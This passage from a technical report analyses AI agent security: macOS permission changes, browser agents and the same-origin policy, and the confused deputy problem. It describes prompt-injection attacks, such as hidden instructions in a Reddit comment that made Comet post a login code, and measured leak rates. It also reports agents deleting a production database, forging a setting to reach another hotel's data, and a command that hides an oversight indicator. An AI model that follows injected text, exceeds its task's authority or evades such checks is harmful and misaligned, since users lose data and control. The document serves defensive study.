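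A blue indicator now appears in the menu bar when one app controls another through the override, so the user has a chance to notice an agent working in an app it shouldn't be using. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, reports that some early testers found the indicator irritating because it also appeared for tools they used all day, such as window managers. They saw no way to dismiss it, but Tsai quotes a report that a Terminal command hides it. If an agent can run that command too, the user can't rely on the indicator to expose a misbehaving agent. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, also reports a menu bar list of apps with Full Disk Access.

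Apple left existing grants in force. In the running example, Terminal would keep its Full Disk Access after the update, and the developer would see the new dialogs only after removing Terminal from the list and adding it again. Makers of backup and assistive software can apply for an entitlement that exempts their new users from the changes. Pogorelec reports that the known apps of these kinds keep the old behaviour for now, even without the entitlement.

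The changes were close to public release in early December. AppleInsider expected the final version later that month (*iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available*, 2026). On December 7, Apple gave developers a release candidate, which becomes the public version if nobody finds further bugs (MacRumors, *macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers*, 2026).

### What remains attached to the app

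Folder limits narrow what an app can read, but macOS still assigns them to the app. Apple mentions backup apps, disk cleaners, file indexers and security apps in its instructions, but not terminals, child processes or agents. It doesn't explain whether a folder limit on a terminal also covers commands run in it. Tsai, Viticci and Pogorelec don't report testing this.

The limit probably covers agents in the terminal, because macOS has long applied a terminal's other grants to the commands run inside it. Every agent there would then share one list of folders. If the developer ran one agent on a tax return in Documents and another on a program in Downloads, the terminal would need access to both folders, and each agent could read the other's folder. The exceptions in the forum cases are a reason to test this before relying on it.

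For the failing test, the developer could remove Terminal's Full Disk Access and, if the project is in a protected folder, allow access to only that folder. This should stop the agent from reading the mail and messages, but not the SSH key or the cloud credentials. If the project is outside the folders TCC protects, the terminal needs no folder grant for this job, and the developer may have been giving it Full Disk Access only to avoid occasional dialogs.

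According to Tsai, an app can't specify which folders it needs or find out which ones the user selected. It has to give instructions in its own window or documentation, which the user then follows by hand in System Settings. This is a bigger problem for an agent than for a backup program, because an agent may need another folder halfway through a job and discover this only when a request fails. Kevin Grant, quoted in the same post, doubts that developers will make their apps work with every combination of permissions a user might choose.

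Tsai also wants a read-only option, since many tasks, such as finding an invoice or summarising a folder of notes, don't require the agent to change anything. Read-only access would keep a mistaken command from destroying the originals, but it wouldn't keep the agent from sending the contents elsewhere. To prevent that, Tsai relies on a separate program that blocks most apps' network access. macOS 27.3 lets the user choose which locations an app can access, but doesn't let the user make that access read-only.

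Some developers object to the extra dialogs. Peter Steinberger, quoted by Tsai, complained that people had asked Apple for fewer alerts so that agents could work without constant supervision, and that Apple had responded with new and scarier ones. He wanted to leave an agent building apps on a Mac with no personal data on it, and the permission system still got in the way. The complaint is fair for a machine like that. The Eclectic Light Company points out that macOS applies its privacy protection to everyone, with no way to opt out, even for a Documents folder with nothing private in it.

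Others accuse Apple of favouring its own agent. Viticci has some sympathy with the argument that Apple benefits from discouraging Full Disk Access for rival agents while its own Siri AI has comparable access. Siri AI doesn't go through the same approval steps or appear in the Full Disk Access list. Heer, quoted by Tsai, predicted in October that Apple would exempt Siri, but didn't think Apple's motive was to protect Siri. Viticci thinks the folder option could help Apple's rivals, since people who don't trust Meta or OpenAI with a whole disk might trust them with one folder.

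The exemption also matters for security, whatever Apple's motive, because Siri AI doesn't appear on the Full Disk Access list, where users would naturally check which agents can read their mail.

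## Agents inside browsers and code editors

In macOS 27.3, users have to confirm that an app can browse websites as them before they can give it full disk access. An agent built into a browser can usually browse as the user from the start, because the browser already holds the user's login sessions. TCC doesn't control which websites a browser opens, so any limit on the agent's use of those sessions has to come from the browser or the websites.

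### How the same-origin policy works

When somebody logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser stores and sends back with later requests so that the site can recognise the user without asking for the password again. A browser may hold cookies for a bank, an email account and an employer's payroll system while running scripts, the small programs inside web pages, from a site the user has never visited before.

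The same-origin policy keeps those scripts from reading other sites' data. Wang, Chen and colleagues describe the check in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026). The browser labels a script with the origin (scheme, host name and port number) of the page it runs on, and labels data with the origin of the page it belongs to. The script can read the data only if all three parts match. Two pages on the same host still have different origins if one uses http and the other https.

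The policy also applies within a page. Many pages contain frames, areas that display a page from another site, such as an advertisement or a payment form. Scripts in the outer page and scripts in the frame can't read each other's content unless the sites explicitly allow it.

None of this restricts the user, who can copy an address from an email and paste it into a shop's order form. Wang and colleagues don't count that as a violation, because the user knowingly chooses to make the transfer.

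### Why the policy doesn't restrict an agent

An agent moves data between sites much as a person does, by reading one page and typing into another. The model receives each page from the browser as text or a screenshot, so no script has to request another origin's data and the browser never applies its same-origin check.

The agent also acts as the user. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes the agent's session as the browser state, including cookies, that identifies it as the user at every site where the user is signed in. If the agent opens the user's email, the browser sends the email cookie, and the request looks like an ordinary customer request to the provider. In the notation used earlier, P(u) covers everything the user can do at these sites, even if the task is only to summarise one online discussion.

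Other web protections fail for related reasons. Websites block injected scripts by removing code from the text that visitors submit, but *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) points out that this can't catch instructions aimed at an agent, which may be ordinary sentences. Some browser protections also depend on a person being present. Browsers let a page open a pop-up only after a click, which an agent can supply, and they show the site's origin in the address bar, which the user may not be watching.

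Browser makers have given their agents quite different powers. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products, one of them in two modes, in January and February 2026.

| Browser agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads other sites' tabs | Types into pages when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | Asks to switch to agent mode |
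| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

All of the browser agents could see pages as the logged-in user sees them. Reading across sites is less dangerous if the agent can't send anything out. Copilot could read every open tab but couldn't fill in a form. Chrome, Claude, Comet and Atlas (in agent mode) could read other sites' frames and also type.

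The researchers showed that on Atlas, a page could use the agent to steal data from a frame inside it, and a frame could do the same to the page around it. The more realistic danger is an advertisement stealing from the page that displays it, since websites now generally keep private information out of frames embedded in other sites.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner found no working attack on the other three agents, but they weren't trying to write sophisticated ones. In their basic test, they asked the agent to do what the page instructed, and the models behind Chrome, Claude and Comet refused. They argue that in browsers like these, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. In their paper, they recommend that people avoid AI browsers for now, but on the accompanying web page they advise only caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome.

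### Disclosed failures and the vendors' replies

One of the best-known failures involved Comet, the browser of the AI search company Perplexity. Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported it in 2025. According to Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*, Comet gave the model part of a web page without distinguishing it from the user's request. The researchers hid instructions in a comment on Reddit, a discussion site. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened an email account where the user was already logged in and posted a login code from it as a public reply, without any further action by the user.

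Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on July 25. Perplexity acknowledged it and issued a fix two days later, but Brave found the fix incomplete. By August 13 the attack no longer seemed to work, and Brave published its findings a week later. It then added a note saying that further testing showed Perplexity still hadn't fully solved the problem. Chaikin and Sahib ask why a browser needs to be able to open the user's email when the task is to summarise a Reddit discussion.

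Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave the vendors whose products they tested more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers call thoughtful replies. Anthropic and Perplexity hadn't replied when the paper came out, and the researchers give two conflicting accounts of Firefox's response. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. This reflects a disagreement about what counts as the flaw. A report without a working malicious prompt is incomplete if the flaw is the prompt itself, but if the flaw is the missing boundary between sites, the vendor can start repairing it before anyone finds such a prompt.

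Complete attacks have continued to appear. At the Black Hat security conference on August 5, 2026, Zenity Labs showed one that worked on Claude, Gemini, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge. Callahan of the news site Forkast reports that the user only had to visit a page with hidden instructions, and that some vendors declined to patch their products.

### How often agents leak data between sites

Demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often. Wang and colleagues tried to measure the success rate using imitation websites. Ten kinds of page, including bank, email and pharmacy pages, held private data. Another five kinds, including GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, held an attacker's instructions. In each run, the user first gave the agent a task involving the private data, then an ordinary task on a page containing the attacker's instructions. The researchers counted a leak only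 if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

In their tests, ChatGPT Atlas, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, leaked in 99 of 150 runs. It leaked in 29 of 30 runs on Google Forms, where an attacker can control the whole page, and in 12 of 30 on GitHub, where an attacker can only post content such as comments. The team had to run Atlas and Comet by hand and tried each pair of pages only three times, so the totals are more reliable than the results for any one pair.

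Every run behind these figures included an attack, and the agent had just handled the data the attacker wanted, so the figures don't give the odds of a leak in ordinary browsing. Without the injected text, the researchers saw no leaks between separate pages.

In tests without an attacker, private data leaked when a private page sat in a frame inside a public one. The user asked for a summary of the whole page in a text box on the public page, and BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, copied private data into the box every time. It was doing more or less what the user had asked, so better resistance to malicious instructions wouldn't necessarily help.

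Wang and colleagues then added SOPGuard, a version of the same-origin policy, to BrowserOS. SOPGuard labels whatever the agent reads with its origin and applies the same labels to any text the model produces from it. If the agent is about to type labelled text into a page from a different origin, SOPGuard stops and asks the user for approval. In their tests, leaks fell to zero, tasks took 2% to 6% longer, and the agent's success rate didn't change significantly. In real use, though, a careless user could still approve a leak.

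An origin check can also require approval for harmless actions and miss harmful ones. In an example from *SPIDES* (2026), an agent checking a discount on a loudspeaker has to copy the product's name from a deals site into a shopping search engine, which is harmless but crosses origins. The SPIDES system, which tracks the flow of information in more detail, needed no approval in 21 runs of this kind. A user's private recovery email address and their public profile may belong to the same site, so an agent could publish the address without crossing an origin.

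### Chrome's list of sites for each task

On January 28, 2026, Google launched auto browse, which lets Gemini open websites and click on a Chrome user's behalf (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). Seven weeks earlier, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) had described a design that limits the agent to certain sites for each task.

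Under this design, Chrome keeps a set of read-only origins, whose pages the agent can read, and a set of read-writable origins, where it can also click and type. If the user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be read-only and the grocery shop read-writable, while the user's bank would be in neither set. If a page contains a frame from an unlisted origin, Chrome doesn't show that frame to the model.

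The model that plans the task can propose new origins, but a separate gating function decides whether they are relevant. This function receives no untrusted web content, so a malicious page can't influence it directly. Once the agent has access to both sites, it can carry data from one to the other, as it must to fill the shopping basket. The design therefore limits where data can leak but doesn't prevent all leaks. If a task requires both the user's email and a public forum, a compromised agent could still post the email on the forum.

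Chrome also uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which receives only metadata about each action the agent proposes and blocks those that don't serve the user's goal. Because a web address can contain private data, Chrome restricts the addresses the model generates to known public ones. The agent must ask the user before it opens banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password, and the model has no direct access to the password. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent will "try to pause" first.

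Google first built a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set. That may be why, a few weeks after Parker's post, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found Chrome's agent reading frames from other sites. They also thought it was unclear how Chrome decides which origins are relevant and how well that decision withstands malicious input.

By August 2026, Google was describing the same architecture to business customers. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) says that Chrome limits agents to origins relevant to the task, but doesn't say whether Chrome now enforces the read-only set. Google runs automated attacks against Chrome's agent and offers up to $20,000 for a demonstrated breach of its boundaries. Neither Parker nor Berschadski reports how often the attacks succeed, so the best public figures on leaks between sites are for other browsers.

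Chrome's origin sets apply to its own agent. Many outside agents control a browser through software testing tools, which were designed on the assumption that whoever connects is trustworthy. In November 2026, Google engineers proposed a restricted session for one such tool, the WebDriver BiDi protocol. According to Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026), an agent would start with only default permissions and have to request more. A list would set which sites it may visit, which commands it may send and which events it may receive, either everywhere or in certain tabs. The browser could show which tabs an agent is operating, and the user could withdraw permissions or stop the agent.

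The proposal is at an early stage. According to Europa Press, the protocol can't yet distinguish an ordinary button from one that deletes data if an agent has permission to click on a page. Chrome's read-writable set has the same limitation, so Chrome's design also needs the critic and the confirmations.

*Prismata* (2026), a research design, limits what an agent can see and click within a page. A model that sees only the user's task decides what kinds of content the agent needs. Cancelling a subscription shouldn't require other people's comments, for example, so Prismata removes them before the agent sees the page. If the task is to buy something, the agent can read customer reviews but can't click on anything in them.

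### Logged-out modes and separate profiles

A simpler approach is to keep the user's cookies from the agent, as Atlas's agent mode can do by working logged out. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had to switch it to a logged-in state to let it see personalised pages, and the setting then persisted. A user who logs the agent in for one purchase may therefore leave it logged in for the next, unrelated task.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends running the agent's browsing in a separate browser instance, with no access to the user's cookies, history or stored data. If a malicious page tells the agent to open the user's email, the agent reaches only a login page. But this also prevents the agent from answering the user's email, or doing much else that people want an AI browser for. The user can log in inside the separate instance when a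 task requires it, but this takes extra effort and exposes that account to the agent.

People can set up something similar with a second browser profile, since each profile has its own cookies. A user who wants help with grocery orders could create a profile for the agent and log in only to the shop. The agent would still have access it doesn't need, such as to old orders and saved addresses, but only within the shop account. This works only if the agent is confined to that profile's windows. An agent that can run commands under the user's operating system account may be able to read the other profile's files.

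For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes a stricter same-origin policy for agents. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. If the list were empty, the agent could send requests anywhere. With one origin listed, it could contact only that origin. With more than one, it couldn't send requests at all, because nobody could tell which page had influenced the model. This would block the Comet attack, but it would also stop an agent from reading one shop's price and then looking up another's. Parker assumes that agents have to work across sites.

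### Extensions and local MCP servers in editors

Unlike the other agents in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Claude for Chrome is an extension, an add-on that the user installs in the browser. It has permission to access pages on all sites and run its own scripts in them, even inside frames from other origins. That makes it unusually powerful for a browser agent, but Chrome still controls which sites an extension can access.

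Extensions for code editors usually have no such limit. In Visual Studio Code and editors based on it, such as Cursor, extensions run in a helper process. On a local project, this process runs under the user's account, so any extension, whether a spelling checker or an agent, can read the user's files, connect to the internet and start other programs. The editor provides functions for working with documents and windows, but extensions can also use the operating system directly. Visual Studio Code can ask whether the user trusts a project before it enables some features. If the user says yes, extensions run with their usual permissions.

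Many agents in editors also use MCP servers. A remote server runs on somebody else's computer and can't open the user's files, but it receives whatever the agent sends. A local server runs on the user's own machine, and the editor typically starts it with a command from a settings file. In the Cursor case described earlier, a file in the project folder contained the command to start Apple's connector for Xcode.

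A local MCP server is normally another child process running under the same account. Its list of tools limits what the agent can ask it to do, but not what the server's own code can do. A server that offers a single tool for looking up train times could still read the developer's SSH key if its code is malicious or has a flaw. Installing one therefore takes as much trust as installing any other program.

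macOS also tends to show these programs' permission requests under the editor's name, because it traces each request back to the app that launched the program. When the Xcode connector ran, macOS asked whether to allow "cursor-vscode" to access Xcode, without naming the connector or the agent using it. *Repeated macOS TCC prompt "Allow cursor-vscode to access Xcode"* describes a user who had to click Allow several times in a row when several agents were running.

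Cursor's staff said the macOS permission requests came from separate helper processes, which macOS couldn't match to one lasting identity. The user got more dialogs, but they didn't correspond to individual agents, so the user couldn't approve one agent and refuse another.

The staff couldn't get the dialog to repeat at first. In their own tests on macOS 26.4, it appeared when MCP servers tried to control Safari, Calendar or Keynote, but clicking Allow once was enough, even after a restart. They asked whether the affected Macs were under a company's remote management, which can interfere with TCC. The user with several agents said theirs was. The staff still went back to the missing entitlement as the explanation.

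### Browser and editor compared

Roesner and Kohlbrenner write that browser security relies on two boundaries. The same-origin policy separates websites from one another, and the browser's sandbox separates web pages from the user's computer. Browser agents cross the boundary between websites because their tasks require it. If an agent can act only through web pages, the boundary around the computer stays mostly intact. Editor agents have to open files and run commands, so they need access to the computer itself.

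| | Agent that works only through web pages | Agent in a code editor without a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Online accounts | Every site where the user is logged in, unless the browser limits the agent | Any account for which the agent can find a key or token |
| Files on the computer | Mostly out of reach, apart from uploads and downloads | All files open to the user's account and the editor's grants |
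| Other programs | Normally can't start them | Starts them as part of its work |
| Add-ons | The browser limits each extension's access | Extensions and local MCP servers run much like ordinary programs |
| Boundary the agent crosses by design | Between one website and another | Between the project and the user's other files and programs |

Suppose the developer with the failing test asks a browser agent to read the error report on the website that hosts the company's code. The agent is logged in to the site as the developer, so it might be able to delete a repository or add a new SSH key to the account, but it can't open the SSH key on the developer's disk. An agent in the editor can read that key but has no browser session at the site, unless it gets one from the browser's files.

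Some agents have both kinds of access, for example an editor agent with an MCP server that controls the user's browser. It can read a private file on disk and type its contents into a web form. Chrome's origin sets apply to websites, so they wouldn't stop the agent from reading the file. Trail of Bits' proposal covers files attached to the conversation by treating them as coming from different origins. To apply the same rule here, the browser would need a record of what the agent had read in the editor.

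## The confused deputy problem

A stranger's text can make an agent that reads it use permissions the stranger lacks. In the running example, a note in a downloaded package might lead the agent to post the developer's SSH key in a bug report. Computer scientists call a program misused in this way a confused deputy.

### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from an incident in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the story with a few inessential details changed. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.

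Tymshare's engineers had also set up the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used. It wrote these to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, the engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory no matter who was running it.

The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler tried to open BILL for writing. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

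Hardy considers the checks the compiler might have made and rejects each one. The compiler couldn't refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse to write any file in SYSX, because somebody with proper access to that directory might want output there. A rule against writing to BILL would have protected only one of several sensitive files, and the engineers would have had to update the compiler whenever they added another. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the engineers added the license, and they could have found the problem only by examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

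The compiler had the permissions of the customer who started it, and the license also let it write in SYSX. It was supposed to use the license to write the statistics and the customer's permissions to write the debugging output. But a program opened a file by giving the operating system the file's name, and it had no way to specify which permission it meant to use. The operating system allowed the request if either the license or the customer's permissions covered it.

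Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose between its two sources of permission. The compiler could now try to open BILL with the customer's permissions, and the operating system would block it. But some programs needed more than two sources, and the system also had permissions for things other than files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, unforgeable references that name a resource and permit its use.

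### Ambient authority

Both of the compiler's sources of permission were ambient authority. Ambient authority is permission that applies to whatever a program does because of who it runs as, without the program naming the permission it uses. A 2016 summary of *Capability Myths Demolished* defines a system as having no ambient authority if programs must select which authority to use each time they access something.

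Ambient authority is convenient because a developer can type a command without choosing a permission for every file it opens. But it separates knowing a file's name from having permission to use the file. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) traces this separation to access control lists, which record beside each file who may use it. A program has to refer to the file by a name that carries no permission, so anyone who learns the name can pass it to a program with more access.

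Miller and colleagues also explain why access control lists usually name user accounts instead of individual processes. Somebody has to keep the names up to date, which is manageable for user accounts but hard for processes that constantly start and exit. An agent fixing a test and the same agent summarising mail may be separate processes, but a list that names only user accounts treats them as the same user.

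### A formal definition

Miller (2019), in *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, a post to a mailing list, knew of no automated tool for finding likely confused deputies. Miller suspected this was because most formal models of access control can't even express the problem. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, offers a definition that needs only the pairs of operation and resource used earlier. Let Priv(p) be the set of pairs open to a person or program p. A requester U and a deputy D meet the definition for an operation o on a resource r if:

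1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the requester lacks the right
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it
3. U sends D a request
4. D performs o on r as a consequence of that request

At Tymshare, U was the customer, D was the compiler, and the pair was (write, BILL). The definition doesn't require malice, so a customer who typed BILL by accident would still have met all four conditions.

An ordinary permission check tests only the second condition. To test the others, the operating system would need information about who made the original request and whether that request caused the action. Gallo points out that two uses of the same right by the same account can look identical even if the account's owner asked for only one of them.

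Read literally, the four conditions also apply when the compiler writes its statistics, because the customer had no right to write to STAT either. Many useful programs exist to do things that their users can't do directly. Gallo deals with this by letting Priv(U) include whatever U is entitled to cause, as well as what U can do alone. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) excludes code that is explicitly willing to act on another party's behalf. Under either approach, somebody has to decide in advance what each requester may cause. That was fairly easy for a compiler with two kinds of output, but is much harder for an agent that accepts any task a user can describe.

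### Who lacks the right when an agent goes wrong

In the running example, the person without the right to read the SSH key is whoever wrote the note in the package. That person has no account on the machine and never started the agent, but all four conditions hold with that person as U if writing text that the agent will read counts as sending a request. The developer is not U, because the developer owns the key and may read it, so the first condition fails.

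Hegelich and colleagues apply Hardy's remark that the compiler "serves two masters" to coding agents. One master is the developer who installed the agent, and the other is whatever outside text or tool description the agent last retrieved. Unlike Tymshare's customer, the second master brings no permissions, so all the agent's authority comes from the developer.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, only for cases in which the user lacks the right to do what they ask of the agent. In its example, an employee asks a company's agent for everyone's salaries. The employee can't open the personnel database, but the agent can, because it also does administrative work. The paper classifies the poisoned package note as indirect prompt injection instead. Both cases fit Gallo's definition, but the distinction is useful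 because they need different remedies. In a third kind of failure, no one who lacks the necessary rights makes a request.

| Failure | Example | Who lacks the right | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | A note in a package leads the agent to post the SSH key | The note's author | Keep outside text from directing permissions its author doesn't have |
| Unprompted error with excess authority | An agent deletes a production database while fixing a test environment | Nobody | Remove permissions the task doesn't need, and make destructive actions reversible |
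| Forbidden request from the user | An employee asks for everyone's salaries | The user | Check the user's own permissions before acting |

The salary request would fail if the agent ran with only the employee's permissions. Coding agents on personal computers usually run with their user's permissions already, so this failure mostly affects shared agents that have their own accounts. This restriction would not protect the SSH key, because the note's author wants to exploit the developer's own permissions.

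The deletion at PocketOS belongs in the second row. According to Crane, no outside text told the agent to delete anything, so a system that traced the source of every instruction would have found only the company's own instructions. Siu and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a cooking assistant that should only order ingredients also buys a frying pan because the recipe recommends a certain brand. Spending limits or a shop account without a saved card would help here, but better detection of malicious text would not.

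Removing excess authority also limits what a confused deputy can do, though outside text can still direct the permissions that the task needs.

### How an agent differs from the compiler

Tymshare's compiler handled the same file name the same way every time. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways agents differ from that compiler. An agent's choice of action is partly random, so it may handle identical requests differently. It also receives instructions and data through a single channel, which makes prompt injection possible.

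Randomness in the model's output limits what testing can establish. If an agent resists an attack in all 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1% (the 95% upper confidence bound), and an attacker can try many times. Teaching the deputy to check whose request it is serving is also less reliable because instructions and data reach the model through a single channel, so it makes that check by reading the same text that the attacker wrote.

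David C (2025) makes a similar argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, and a careless website runs them. Developers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. Language models cannot separate the two this way, because they only predict the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore calls them "inherently confusable" deputies, and advises developers to limit the harm from prompt injection and not to use models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

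Whether an agent attempts an unauthorised action depends heavily on the model and the wording of the attack. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests of 27 models with injected instructions that presented an unauthorised action as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and 15 flagship models in 19%, though individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. One model, mistral-large, went from 3% with a crude instruction to 46% with one tailored to the task, so a model's record against crude attacks is weak evidence of how it will handle better ones. These figures count attempts in a test environment, not successful thefts, and the tests did not include the newest models of late 2026.

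Mellafe Zuvic also examined what happens after a model attempts such an action. Three popular toolkits for building agents let developers choose which tools an agent can use, but none checked by default whether the values in a request were permitted. In a demonstration, LangChain, one of the three, allowed a request to redirect a shop's payouts to an attacker's account because the tool was on the agent's list and the account number was in the right format. A separate check blocked the same request by comparing the account with a list of the shop's verified accounts, which neither the model nor the text could change. This kind of check works well when the permitted values fit on a short list, but it's harder to apply to a command that runs a project's tests.

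Baig and colleagues show that an agent can reach data outside its job even when software checks the values. They studied a service that holds many hotels' data, where some users manage several hotels. In one version, the agent named a hotel in its request, and the service checked whether the user was entitled to that hotel's data. In 26 of 41 trials with a plausible pretext, agents requested data for a hotel outside the current job, and the service supplied it every time because the user was entitled to it. When the researchers moved the hotel's name from the request to a separate setting, agents could no longer ask for another hotel. But they could edit that setting, and in 12 of 56 trials they forged it to get around the restriction.

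Because of these differences, Hardy's diagnosis only partly applies to agents. The compiler's code already distinguished statistics from debugging output, and lacked only a way to tell the operating system which permission to use for each. An agent has that problem too, but fixing it wouldn't be enough. If the kernel let an agent choose between the developer's permissions and those of a package's author, the model would still have to work out whose wishes each action served, and injected text interferes with that judgement. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes the ambiguity in the traditional case as being about which party the deputy serves, and in an agent's case as being about what the user intended.

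Rajani and colleagues found a related limit in ordinary programs. They proved that capabilities stop many confused deputy attacks in which the attacker designates the target explicitly, as the customer did with BILL, but not all attacks in which the designation is implicit. Capabilities could rule out every attack only under restrictions that made the researchers' small programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. Agents are routinely open to implicit designation. For example, the note in the package doesn't have to include the SSH key's location, because the agent can find it.

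Rajani and colleagues instead proposed tracking provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from and what it has influenced. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) applies this approach to agents and includes machine-checked proofs that the tracking is sound. On simulated banking tasks, Garby's agent resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Such systems control which data each call to the model receives and where the results may go, so they work without identifying which sentence swayed the model. Siu and colleagues consider identifying that sentence an open research problem, for which current methods give only rough answers. The fourth condition in Gallo's definition, that the request caused the action, is therefore difficult to test for an agent.

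Knowing where an instruction came from isn't enough to decide whether an action is legitimate. A user may tell an agent to follow a recipe on a website, and *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) treats the recipe's instructions as authorised within that task. Siu and colleagues similarly accept an instruction from an outside source if the action serves the user's goal. But they also want to block a recipe page that tells the agent which of the user's payment cards to use. Paying for the ingredients serves the user's goal, so their rule appears to allow this.

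Outside text can also influence an agent even when it contains no instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* gives the example of an agent that reviews a research paper too favourably because the text describes the paper as widely regarded as the best in its field. The user gave the agent permission to write the review, and the agent uses no other permission. The failure is in the agent's judgement rather than its access, so the confused deputy model doesn't describe it well.

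### Permission re-delegation between Android apps

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues built and tested a similar rule for phones. They studied Android apps, which each have their own permissions but can send one another messages. Re-delegation happens when an app with a permission uses it on behalf of an app that lacks it, without the user's involvement.

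The researchers first checked 872 apps to see where this might be possible: the 16 core apps in Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. They counted an app as at risk if it had significant permissions and a background component that any other app could contact. By this measure, 320 apps (37%) were at risk, including 11 of the 16 core apps.

An attack on an at-risk app may not work, so they then searched the core apps' code for paths from a public component to a protected function, and wrote attacks to confirm them. They found 15 vulnerabilities in five core apps. For example, an app without the necessary permissions could get the Settings app to turn Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking on and off, or make the clock app sound an alarm that continued until the user shut the clock app down. The search tool probably missed some vulnerabilities, and the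 team didn't look for any in the hundreds of other apps.

Few developers guarded against this. In a random sample of 50 apps with public components, only one protected a background component by checking the sender's permissions at runtime. Felt and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to do so, because the harm falls on the user and not on the deputy app. They wanted a defence that didn't depend on developers, and rejected capabilities partly because a badly written app could still use its own capability instead of the requester's.

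Their defence, IPC Inspection, makes the operating system reduce an app's permissions when it receives a message. If requester R sends a message to deputy D at time t, then

Pₜ(D) = Pₜ₋₁(D) ∩ Pₜ₋₁(R),

so D keeps only the permissions that both apps had. If a game that can't send texts asks a dialler app to send one, the dialler loses its own permission to do so and the request fails. The reduction carries along a chain of apps. To avoid disrupting an app that the user has open, the system normally starts a separate copy to handle the message. This stopped all the attacks the researchers had found.

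The rule also interfered with apps that cooperate legitimately. An app called Beer Cloud used a barcode scanner app to read beer labels and identify the beers. Beer Cloud had no camera permission, so under IPC Inspection the scanner couldn't have used the camera on its behalf. Either Beer Cloud would have had to request camera access that it never used directly, or the system would have had to prompt the user each time. In a sample of 20 apps, 11 deliberately offered services to other apps or used other apps' services, and might have needed small changes.

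The 37% figure counts phone apps from 2011 that had public components, so it can't be used to estimate how many agents are vulnerable. Android can identify the app that sent a message and look up its permissions. When an agent reads a file, however, the kernel has no record of who wrote the text inside, and the author usually has no permissions on the machine to look up.

IPC Inspection also makes an exception for replies, so an app that requests something from another app keeps its permissions after receiving the response. Felt and colleagues recognised that a malicious reply could cause an attack, but thought this uncommon, and the exception kept useful apps working. Beer Cloud, for example, needed its location permission after the scanner had returned a barcode. The exception matters much more for agents because replies are the main danger to them. Web pages, downloaded packages and command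 output all reach an agent in response to its own requests.

Without the exception, the rule would be too strict for most agent tasks. A package's author has no rights on the developer's machine, so an agent that read the package's documentation would lose every permission and couldn't finish repairing the test. An older scheme, history-based access control, does reduce permissions after a reply, but lets a program request them back once it has checked what it received. Felt and colleagues rejected this because developers might restore the permissions automatically whenever something failed. In an agent, the same model that had just read the reply would often do the checking.

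## Object capabilities

A capability both names a resource and permits its use, which removes the choice that Hardy's compiler got wrong. A program in a capability system can use only the references that other programs have given it, instead of drawing on all of an account's permissions. The "object" in the name comes from object-oriented programming, where a program consists of small bundles of code and data that act on one another through references.

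### Passing an open file instead of a name

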